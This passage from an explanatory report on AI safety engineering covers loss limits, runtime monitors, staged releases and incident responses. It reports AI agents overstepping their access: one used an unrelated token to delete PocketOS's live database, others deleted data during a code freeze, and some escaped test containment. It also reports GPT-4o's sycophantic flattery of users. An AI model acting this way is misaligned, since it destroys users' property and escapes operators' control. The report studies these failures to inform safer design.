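Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* reports a similar trade-off for a simulated robot arm working near a person. Over 10,000 scenarios, each protective measure made the arm safer, and combining them all worked better than using any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the arm would have finished safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but gives no figures.

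### A limit on refunds

Designers of software agents rarely have equations for which states are safe, so they rely more on containment, limits and undo. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds. The payment system, which the agent cannot change, pays out no more than $1,000 a day for it. The agent's permission also expires after two days unless an employee checks its work and renews it. A fault that starts just after a renewal can then cost the shop at most

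$1,000 × 2 = $2,000.

If the shop recovers 80% of the money, it loses $400. In general,

largest loss = daily limit × days until the agent stops × share not recovered.

The formula contains no probabilities and no list of faults, so the maximum loss is the same whether the model misreads the refund policy, a customer tricks it or a software bug pays every refund a hundred times. The shop can also use it to compare improvements. Halving the limit, stopping the agent after one day or recovering 90% of the money would each reduce the maximum loss to $200.

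If a $1,000 daily limit resets at midnight, an agent that malfunctions from 6 p.m. on Monday to 6 p.m. on Wednesday can pay out $1,000 on each of three dates, or $3,000. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period keeps the total to $2,000. Ten agents with separate limits could still lose $20,000 to the same fault, so they also need a joint limit. Two days is the maximum only because the permission expires automatically. If stopping the agent depends on somebody noticing the fault, two days is an estimate.

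The recovery rate is the least reliable number, because a shop that usually gets back 80% of mistaken refunds may recover very little from an organised group of thieves. It is safer to treat the $2,000 as the limit on the loss and the $400 as a forecast.

The limit doesn't prevent harms that involve no payment. The agent could refuse refunds that customers are owed, or send one customer's address to another. Containment can prevent the second harm if the agent can access only the record of the customer it is dealing with. Neither mechanism prevents wrongful refusals, because refusing refunds is part of the agent's job.

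A limit can also block legitimate payments. After a product recall, the agent might reach its $1,000 limit by mid-morning, and an employee would then be tempted to remove the limit on the busiest day of the year. People can undermine a margin too. If the shop kept more cash than it expected to need, the extra would cover an unexpected loss from any cause, but only if nobody had already spent it on something routine.

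### When agents delete live data

Recent deletions by software agents test these claims fairly well, because the harm is familiar and the cause is new. *HYCU Found 30+ Ways to Destroy a Git Repo* (Smith, 2026) reports that the backup company HYCU argues agents are a third cause of data loss, alongside ransomware and human error. Only five of those ways to destroy a code repository exist because of agents, and a good copy kept elsewhere would help against the older ones too. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of agents causing damage without any attacker. HYCU and Cyera both sell data protection, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem.

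The best-documented case involves PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) gives the founder's account. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a practice copy of the company's system) when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

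Several mechanisms failed. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the data through a request to Railway, so that rule did not strictly apply. Another instruction, never to guess, was broad enough to apply but did not prevent the deletion. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems the agent connects to must enforce the limits.

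The agent was supposed to work only in the staging environment, but containment failed because the token gave it access to everything in the company's account. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

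Undo failed at first but worked later. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. PocketOS's own backups were on the deleted volume, and the newest other copy that Crane could use was three months old. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, which the token could not access. About three days after the deletion, Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

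Railway had designed those backups for events such as hardware failures and natural disasters. They also worked against an agent because the copies were out of reach regardless of what destroyed the original.

Other cases turned out worse. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions an agent that deleted a cloud database and its snapshots, the copies meant for restoring it, which the agent could also access. SecurityLab's *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. danilchenko, in *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, lists a 2025 case where an agent from the software company Replit destroyed a founder's database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

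Copies kept out of reach help only if they work. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season weeks before its release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the surviving raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

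Two other Railway customers lost data, with no sign that an agent was involved. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing a company's records to a command inside the database. The customer asked for the same kind of rescue that PocketOS had received, and was told that Railway's safeguard covered deleted volumes, whereas this volume was intact and only its contents were gone. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2 describes a case where the data had disappeared before the oldest backup was made. Every backup was therefore a copy of an empty database, and Railway had to reconstruct the records from the deleted data.

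A backup protects against an unforeseen cause of data loss if nothing that can delete the original can also delete the copy, if the copy includes whatever was lost, and if someone notices the loss before the last good copy expires. A company can check the first two conditions by restoring the data using only what would remain if its most powerful token were used to delete everything it could. The third depends on how long the company keeps old copies.

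Limiting how fast agents can delete files would also help, since they work too fast for anyone to step in. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted over 460 files a second. With a limit of 100 deletions a minute, enforced from outside the agent, it would have deleted about 170 files in that time. Prisma, which develops a database tool, has gone further and made its software refuse the most destructive commands from agents until a person consents. It now considers this insufficient and wants a system in which an agent cannot start such an action at all.

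These cases cannot show how often each mechanism works, because successes rarely make the news, such as when an agent lacks the access to delete anything or a company restores its data within an hour. The cases are better evidence of how protections fail. Containment can fail even when designers have paid close attention to it, since agents have left test environments that were supposed to hold them.

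Undo also fails for some harms, however good the backups are. If the PocketOS agent had published the rental customers' records instead of deleting them, Railway's copies would not have helped. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a strategy of recovering from failures does not directly apply where the harm is irreversible. In such cases, containment or an envelope has to prevent the harm.

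## Can a system recognise a situation its designers did not foresee?

Backups and spending limits reduce the damage from a surprise without detecting that anything is unusual. A car that could recognise a strange obstacle could slow down before reaching it, and a system that reads medical images could pass a strange scan to a radiologist. Engineers usually attempt this with out-of-distribution detection, which measures how much an input differs from the training data. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a train whose model detects adults on the track but not children or unicyclists, because the training data included neither. A good out-of-distribution detector would flag the unicyclist even without a rule about unicycles.

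### Scores and thresholds

The method has four steps:

1. Engineers choose a score that should be low for inputs like the training data and high for others.
2. They calculate the score for ordinary examples that the model did not train on.
3. They set a threshold that most of these examples stay below, often 95% of them.
4. In operation, the system scores every input. If the score is above the threshold, the system ignores the model's output and switches to a fallback, such as a lower speed or a human decision.

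Step 3 sets the false alarm rate on ordinary inputs, here 5%, but does not determine how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches.

Many scores use the model's own confidence. If a classifier gives a picture a 98% probability of showing a cat and 2% of showing a dog, the score is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. An even split gives 0.5. Other scores use features, the numbers that the model calculates from a picture just before it chooses an answer. A common one is the squared Mahalanobis distance between a picture's features f and the average features μ of the nearest class:

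(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training pictures hardly differ.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither kind of score measures what engineers want to know. Low confidence means that the model cannot distinguish between the classes it was trained on, which could happen with an ordinary photograph of a cat beside a dog. But a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain whatever features the model uses to tell cats from dogs.

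Features have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance would rank a picture of a dog as less familiar than a picture of a known class only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Larger models did poorly too. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the usual confidence scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 models.

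The National Academies explain this by calling deep learning "lazy", because a model learns only what its training task requires. A model trained to separate cats from trucks does not need to learn how cats differ from dogs. Training on more varied data helps, but nobody can guarantee that the data varies in every way that future situations might.

One remedy is to add a class for "anything else", but engineers then have to guess what unforeseen inputs will look like, which the detector was meant to make unnecessary. Li and colleagues added such a class to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. It worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice.

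A detector that scores one input at a time can also miss a gradual change. If a hospital's patients slowly become older, every individual scan may still look normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore recommends also looking for shifts across many inputs. It treats out-of-distribution detection as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on sensors, context and the model's response time.

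### Unfamiliar but harmless, familiar but wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect danger, because a system can operate safely in unfamiliar conditions. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained a small neural network to control the cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. A run counted as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed near the centre for 20 time steps. Under many of the new settings, the pole stayed up even though the motion was very unlike anything in training, so an out-of-distribution alarm would have interrupted a controller that was still working.

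Lin and colleagues prefer to predict whether the machine is about to break a stated safety limit. Their monitor forecasts a range for the remaining safety margin and raises an alarm if the range includes a violation. To keep the forecasts honest in new conditions, it adjusts δ, the error rate it uses to set the width of the range, after each step:

new δ = old δ + γ(target − e).

Here e is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.05, a miss lowers δ by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next range. A correct forecast raises δ by 0.5 points, which narrows it. Nine correct forecasts therefore balance one miss, and over a long run the share of misses approaches 10% however the inputs change. This guarantees only the average, so the misses could still fall in the few moments that matter. The method also assumes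 that the monitor has the exact positions of the obstacles.

The opposite mistake, trusting a familiar input on which the model is wrong, is more dangerous. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured its frequency using a detector that found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. They added monitors that reject suspicious images, each set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. Three monitors based on unfamiliarity hardly helped, as the detector found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the images they accepted.

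A monitor trained on the detector's actual misses raised the figure to 84.5%. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model, and rejects images where the two do not match. Some of its advantage comes from learning from labelled failures, though a simpler monitor with the same labels reached only 69.1%. Learning from known failures helped less on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches, tattoos and bad weather, where the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. On sketches, two of the three unfamiliarity monitors did better than the monitor trained on misses.

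*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a model that locates the runway in synthetic pictures of an aircraft's approach. The test compared three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. The second flags pictures with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges. The third looks for unusual activity inside the model. The table gives shares of all 2,212 pictures.

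| Monitor | Wrong results that got through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model's internal activity | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitor for unfamiliar pictures did little better than rejecting pictures at random. It rejected 20% of the pictures that the model got wrong and 19% of those that it got right. The monitor of internal activity clearly improved on chance, rejecting 20% of the pictures that the model got wrong and 8% of those that it got right. All three monitors together halved the errors but rejected 41% of all pictures. They left errors on 10.5% of all pictures, while rejecting 41% at random would have left errors on 12.0%. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too much for safety-critical use.

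The unfamiliarity monitor was much better at catching errors when the researchers degraded the pictures. With a medium blur, the model was wrong on 42.1% of pictures, and the unfamiliarity monitor rejected every picture. The monitor of internal activity caught fewer than a quarter of those errors. But with a medium frosted-glass blur, the unfamiliarity monitor also missed most of the errors. It seems to suit unforeseen changes that affect the whole picture and that its four measurements can detect.

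### When hazards are rare

False alarms are a bigger problem in operation than in these tests, because real hazards are so much rarer. Suppose that 1 camera frame in 10,000 is truly hazardous, and a detector catches 95% of those frames with a false alarm rate of 1%. A million frames then give these results:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

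Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. At ten frames a second, a million frames is about 28 hours of driving, with a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Even if the detector caught every hazardous frame, 99% of its alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Such an alarm still raises the estimated probability of a hazard from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. That could justify easing off the accelerator or running a slower, more careful check, but it would not justify an emergency stop on a motorway, which can cause a crash.

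If the careful check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, it would confirm about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, an odd shadow that triggers the detector may also mislead the careful check.

### Monitors connected to the brakes

High detection scores can also be misleading. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conventional detector separated damaged roads from clean ones almost perfectly. But the pictures of clean and damaged roads came from different collections, taken with different cameras in different places, and the researchers attribute the score to those differences.

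Connecting a monitor to a vehicle's brakes and counting crashes is a more direct test. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this in a simulator, using scenarios designed to cause collisions. Each version of the car drove 1,000 runs. If the monitor's risk estimate crossed a threshold, the car braked to a stop.

The researchers compared three monitors. A simple rule raised an alarm when another road user's predicted path overlapped the car's planned path. A learned monitor used only the planner's internal data, and a combined monitor learned from both that data and the paths. The table shows how often the car crashed.

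| Scenario | No monitor | Simple rule | Internal data only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

All three monitors prevented many crashes. The combined monitor had the fewest crashes on average, but the one that used only internal data did best in head-on scenarios, where the simple rule hardly helped. A general measure of the planner's uncertainty, based on how much its plan changed when parts of the network were randomly switched off, distinguished dangerous plans from safe ones no better than chance.

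Nearly every scenario was dangerous, so this test shows little about unnecessary braking. Xiong and colleagues examined false alarms separately, on recordings of real driving with four different planners. They counted episodes in which the planned path came within a metre of another road user. At one false alarm every two minutes, the combined monitor detected only 34% to 54% of these episodes. It detected 71% to 84% at one false alarm every 30 seconds. The recordings totalled 50 minutes, too short to measure a more acceptable rate such as one false alarm an hour.

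There is less evidence for robot arms. In *FailSafe* (2025), a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures as well as text, takes control of the arm every ten steps, looks for signs of failure and makes a correction if it finds any. This raised the success rates of two already capable robot models by 8.0% and 4.0%, on tasks for which the developers had collected examples of failure.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) looks for warning signs in a robot model's internal activity but does not test a fallback. It proposes a next test that would measure false alarms, misses and how much time each warning leaves to act, since even an accurate warning can't prevent a failure if it arrives too late.

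### A language model examines the scene

Some unforeseen situations combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way. A car may treat traffic lights carried on the back of a lorry as real signals. A diver's flag on the water means people are below, but a ship's collision avoidance system would detect only a small floating object. Recognising such cases requires general knowledge, which language and vision-language models have, but getting an answer from them in time is difficult.

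Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, address this by doing the slow work in advance. Their system, FORTRESS, works as follows on a drone:

1. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible landing places in the camera picture, such as empty flat roofs. This takes about 6 seconds.
2. Another model lists dangers that might arise nearby, such as "near human" or "high temperature". This takes 4 to 16 seconds.
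3. A third model converts descriptions into numbers, so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The system uses descriptions of safe scenes to decide how close to each danger a new scene may come.
4. If a separate monitor raises an alarm, the drone checks its surroundings against the dangers in about 0.01 seconds and plans a route to a landing place in about 1.3 seconds.

A person and a ladder are each ordinary on a building site, but a person on a ladder comes close to the danger "worker injury".

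In simulation, FORTRESS found a safe route to a roof more than 90% of the time. Two alternatives did worse. One ignored this kind of danger and planned routes close to a rooftop party, while the other kept 4 metres away from every object and often found no route. But each test began after an alarm, so the success rate covers the choice of fallback and not the detection of the problem. A drone flying at 10 m/s would also travel 13 metres during a planning delay of only 1.3 seconds.

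In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) give the model less freedom. Software draws numbered routes on the ship's camera image, all of which stay on open water. A vision-language model picks one or holds the ship in position, and a human operator can take over with a joystick at any time. The fallback has to keep the ship safe until the operator takes over, which could take more than 20 seconds in earlier experiments with inland vessels.

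On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds were nearly as good at scene understanding as slower ones. The system matched people's choices better than simple geometric rules did, and kept the ship further from fires. The whole sequence, from alert to human takeover, worked in a trial on the water, but one success cannot establish a failure rate.

Runwal and colleagues run a vision-language model continuously beside a car's driving software instead of waiting for an alarm. They cut each check from about 25 seconds to half a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres. Accuracy is a larger problem than speed. On still pictures, the model caught only 47% of anomalies. One method of compressing the model was competitive on still pictures, but with it the model caught only 10.6% of anomalies on video. The researchers tested the model on existing pictures and videos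 and did not let it control a car.

A car can also respond to an odd scene correctly, such as by slowing down for a mattress on the road, or incorrectly, such as by driving into it. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a vision-language model judge what the scene requires before it sees what the car did. A fixed rule then compares the required action with the actual one. On 235 generated video clips, this caught 77.3% of inappropriate actions, compared with 53.6% when the model judged the whole video at once, but false alarms rose from 7.2% to 12.0%.

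A monitor with those rates would still confirm mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. If it rechecked the 10,094 alarms in the invented example, it would confirm about 73 real ones and 1,200 false ones, so only 6% of the confirmed alarms would be real.

### Judgement where the rules run out

These systems rely on a model's general judgement because nobody can write a rule for every scene, and the same argument applies to assistants and software agents. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. A model that has learned the reason for a rule may be able to apply that reason to a case the rule's author never considered. For example, an agent that has learned why it must not delete live data might also pause before overwriting it.

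The constitution still has firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Under it, Claude should also generally put safety first when aims conflict, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

The main objection is that judgement is hard to check. Engineers can read a rule that limits refunds to $1,000 and work out what it will do in any situation. They can only test a model's judgement on sample cases, which reveal little about situations nobody thought to include. A model can also give a convincing reason for a bad decision.

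Many copies of a model can also make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 cars meet the same new situation, and each has a 1% chance of misjudging it. If their mistakes were independent, about ten cars would misjudge it, and almost never more than 30. If they all ran the same model and responded identically, there would be a 1% chance that all 1,000 misjudged it. The average is ten cars in both cases, but emergency services cannot plan for 1,000 cars going wrong at once.

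This concern also applies to rules, which a fleet usually shares too. Waymo's cars followed one rule about asking for help at dark traffic lights, and it stranded many of them at once. The advantage of a rule is that someone could have predicted this failure by reading it and imagining a citywide power cut.

In Yang's tests of safeguards for software agents, a rule list combined with an AI judge missed fewer dangerous actions than two AI judges did. This result supports using AI judgement to extend rules rather than replace them.

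Ganai and colleagues compared two ways of using a model's knowledge. In one, they asked an OpenAI model directly whether a scene was safe. In the other, their system compared the scene with about ten dangers listed beforehand. The table shows each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe scenes and the share of unsafe scenes it classified correctly.

| Scenes | Asking directly, three models | Listed dangers, three text models |
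|---|---|---|
| Boats (synthetic) | 76% to 83% | 72% to 97% |
| Road vehicles (synthetic) | 61% to 86% | 78% to 90% |
| Walking robot on a building site | 64% to 87% | 66% to 90% |

The best result in each row came from listed dangers, but the choice of text model mattered a lot. The model that scored 97% on boats scored only 73% on the building site. The OpenAI models are also well behind current ones, so asking directly may work better now. Regardless of these scores, the list has the practical advantage that engineers can read it before the robot moves and add any missing dangers.

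Neither experiment compares a model trained on explanations with one trained only on rules, so neither tests Anthropic's approach directly. They do suggest that a model can use its judgement to identify possible dangers or choose between actions, while fixed limits outside the model rule out the worst results. Christensen and colleagues build their ship's fallback this way, but such limits can exclude the right action. If every approved route passes close to a burning boat and holding position is no safer, the model cannot invent another route, and the ship depends on its operator.

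## What can people do once an unforeseen hazard appears?

If every approved route passes a burning boat, the ship's operator has to improvise within seconds. Most unforeseen hazards give people more time but are harder to recognise, and the harm continues until somebody acts. First, someone has to notice the problem and decide that it is serious. They can then stop the system or go back to an earlier version, which gives engineers time to repair the fault and tell others about it.

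Until the system stops, the total harm is roughly

harm per use × uses per day × days until it stops.

Suppose people use an AI assistant 10 million times a day, and a new version harms someone in 1 use per 100,000, or 100 cases a day. If the developer needs a day to notice the pattern, two days to decide what to do and another day to restore the old version, there will be 400 cases by then.

Engineers can do little in advance to reduce the harm an unforeseen hazard causes per use, since they do not know what the hazard is. But they can limit how many people use a new version at first and prepare to withdraw it quickly.

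### Releasing to 1% of users first

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and adds more only if nothing goes wrong. With 1% of the traffic, the assistant's new version handles 100,000 uses a day and causes about one case a day instead of 100. The chance of seeing at least one case in three days is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%.

A full release would reach the same 95% in 43 minutes, after the same number of expected cases. The small release helps afterwards, while people are still working out what happened. If they need four days, the 1% release causes about four more cases and the full release about 400.

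| Harm per use | Days at 1% for a 95% chance of a case | Cases in four days at 1% | Cases in four days at full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 4 | 400 |
| 1 in 1 million | 30 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 1 in 10 million | 300 | 0.04 | 4 |

Few developers would wait 300 days, so they usually widen a release in steps. Three days at 1% and three at 10% add up to 3.3 million uses. If no case appears, the developer can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 1 in 1.1 million. A rate just under that limit could still mean about nine cases a day after full release, so the developer has to keep the old version available.

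These figures assume someone recognises every case. If only one affected person in ten reports the problem, the three days become 30. Harms that resemble everyday complaints take even longer to detect. Suppose users of the old version already report the same kind of distress in 1 use per 10,000, which is 10 reports a day at 1% of traffic, and the new version raises this to 11 a day. The increase would begin to stand out only after 40 days, when the developer would have about 440 reports instead of 400, because chance alone often moves such a total by 20 in either direction.

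Some hazards do not appear in a small or short release. A few Waymo cars would not have overloaded the remote staff during San Francisco's power cut. A three-day release in dry weather would not expose flood hazards, and people may take months to become dependent on a chatbot.

### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

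The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and personality, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experts and a trial with a small number of users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had not yet brought its research on emotional reliance into the process. The user trial tracked ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. People often like being agreed with, so sycophancy could look like an improvement on these measures. A longer trial with the same measures would probably just have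 made OpenAI more confident.

Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against good metrics and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it, but the staff did not foresee that this update would make it so much worse.

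| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The new instructions were a quick way to reduce the harm from each use. The full rollback was slower because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. About five days passed between the first users getting the model and the end of the rollback. The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

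ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Holding the update at 1% would have limited it to roughly 5 million of them. However, OpenAI recognised the problem partly through user feedback, so it might have taken longer to notice with a hundredth of the users.

OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine, so it is unclear whether their doubts should have blocked this one. If they have doubts about every update, blocking a launch each time would mean never launching anything. But a vague warning can justify a delay even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a week's delay costs $100,000 and gives the team enough time to find the problem, while a bad launch costs $2 million. The delay is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the testers are right. The team could use that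 week to ask them for examples and turn those into a test.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the numbers looked good. The tests help against a hazard that is now known, but the second change could also help with hazards nobody has listed yet. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain updates early, though these volunteers may differ from the people most at risk, such as those who rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

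### Waymo's cars and the floods

OpenAI could go back to an earlier version that worked better, but Waymo had no earlier software that could deal with floods. Its main option was to keep its cars off the road.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and carried on, according to the report Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The car ended up in a creek in San Antonio (Claims Journal, *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods*, 2026).

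The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them and had already applied the restrictions, so it did not have to wait for owners to bring their cars in. But the restrictions only made the cars less likely to encounter floods, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

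The restrictions failed in Atlanta on 20 May because the flooding began before the weather service issued a flash flood alert. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a journalist whose car got stuck three times, so a 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. Alerts also cover only one cause of flooding, and Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to another, a burst water main.

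Waymo stopped its Atlanta service for a week, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). It also paused service in Texas because of a forecast, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026).

By the time a storm hit San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo knew about the hazard, had restricted where its cars drove and had practice pausing service. It told reporters it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before stopping them, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Riders learned of the pause shortly after 11 a.m.

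Cars were already stuck by then. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that stopped at about 10:20 in front of water spouting from a manhole, blocking one of the few passable lanes. Other drivers had to go through deeper water to get around it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Unlike the car in April, which endangered itself by driving into the water, this one stayed out of the worst of it but endangered other people. The April changes may have had nothing to do with this, since they concerned faster roads.

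Waymo paused service about 40 minutes after that car stopped, faster than OpenAI responded. But OpenAI had to discover that something was wrong, while Waymo had to decide when a known danger was close enough to justify stopping. Waymo had paused service in San Francisco the previous Christmas after a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, so going by that earlier decision, it could have stopped sooner in November.

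An early pause is particularly valuable for cars because stopping the service does not clear them from the streets. During the December power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Cars cannot return that way once the streets are under water. The next time heavy weather approached, Waymo paused its Bay Area service early, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, because of forecasts and exceptionally high tides, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. Riders lose the service needlessly, however, when a forecast is wrong.

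### People need time, attention and authority

Human supervisors can help with unforeseen hazards because they can respond to situations that no rule covers. In Atlanta, Waymo's staff twice reversed the journalist's car out of trouble, once in a flooded church car park and once under a bridge. When the app estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes, she spoke to customer service, and a car with a human driver picked her up in about 20 minutes.

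However, the staff helped only after the car was stuck. Between the two rescues, it drove into another flooded road at normal speed and took 5 to 10 minutes to get out by itself. Under the bridge, other drivers were getting through more easily in the left lane, while the Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper. A person at the wheel could have copied them, but a remote assistant who joins after the car has stopped is too late to do so.

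Improvising is also slow. One rider in the November flood told the Chronicle that three specialists took half an hour to get her car into the right-hand lane. If every car took one assistant that long, a team of 30 would need five hours to free 300 cars. Another rider, who had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half, could no longer reach support. With software agents there may be no time to improvise, since the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

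OpenAI's testers had time and were paying attention, and some noticed a problem that the tests missed. But they lacked the authority to hold back the launch. One remedy is to let any supervisor pause a release and require someone more senior to approve resuming it. This works where a mistaken pause does much less harm than a mistaken launch, as is usually the case with a chatbot update. Pausing is riskier with a car in traffic, where a supervisor also has to decide where the car should stop.

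Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, although "support" could reasonably include enough staff for an emergency.

These cases suggest that people are better at limiting the harm from an unforeseen hazard that develops slowly than at preventing harm from one that develops quickly, though they cannot show how often supervisors succeed. They also suggest that a company should measure how long a rescue takes before it decides how many cars to run.

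### Duties for risks that nobody knew about

The most direct American guidance on unknown risks is in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations follow procedures for responding to and recovering from a previously unknown risk once someone has identified it. It also recommends assigning responsibility for switching off a system that does not behave as intended. Both recommendations would have been relevant to OpenAI and Waymo, but the framework sets no deadlines or penalties, and a response procedure does not help until someone has recognised the problem.

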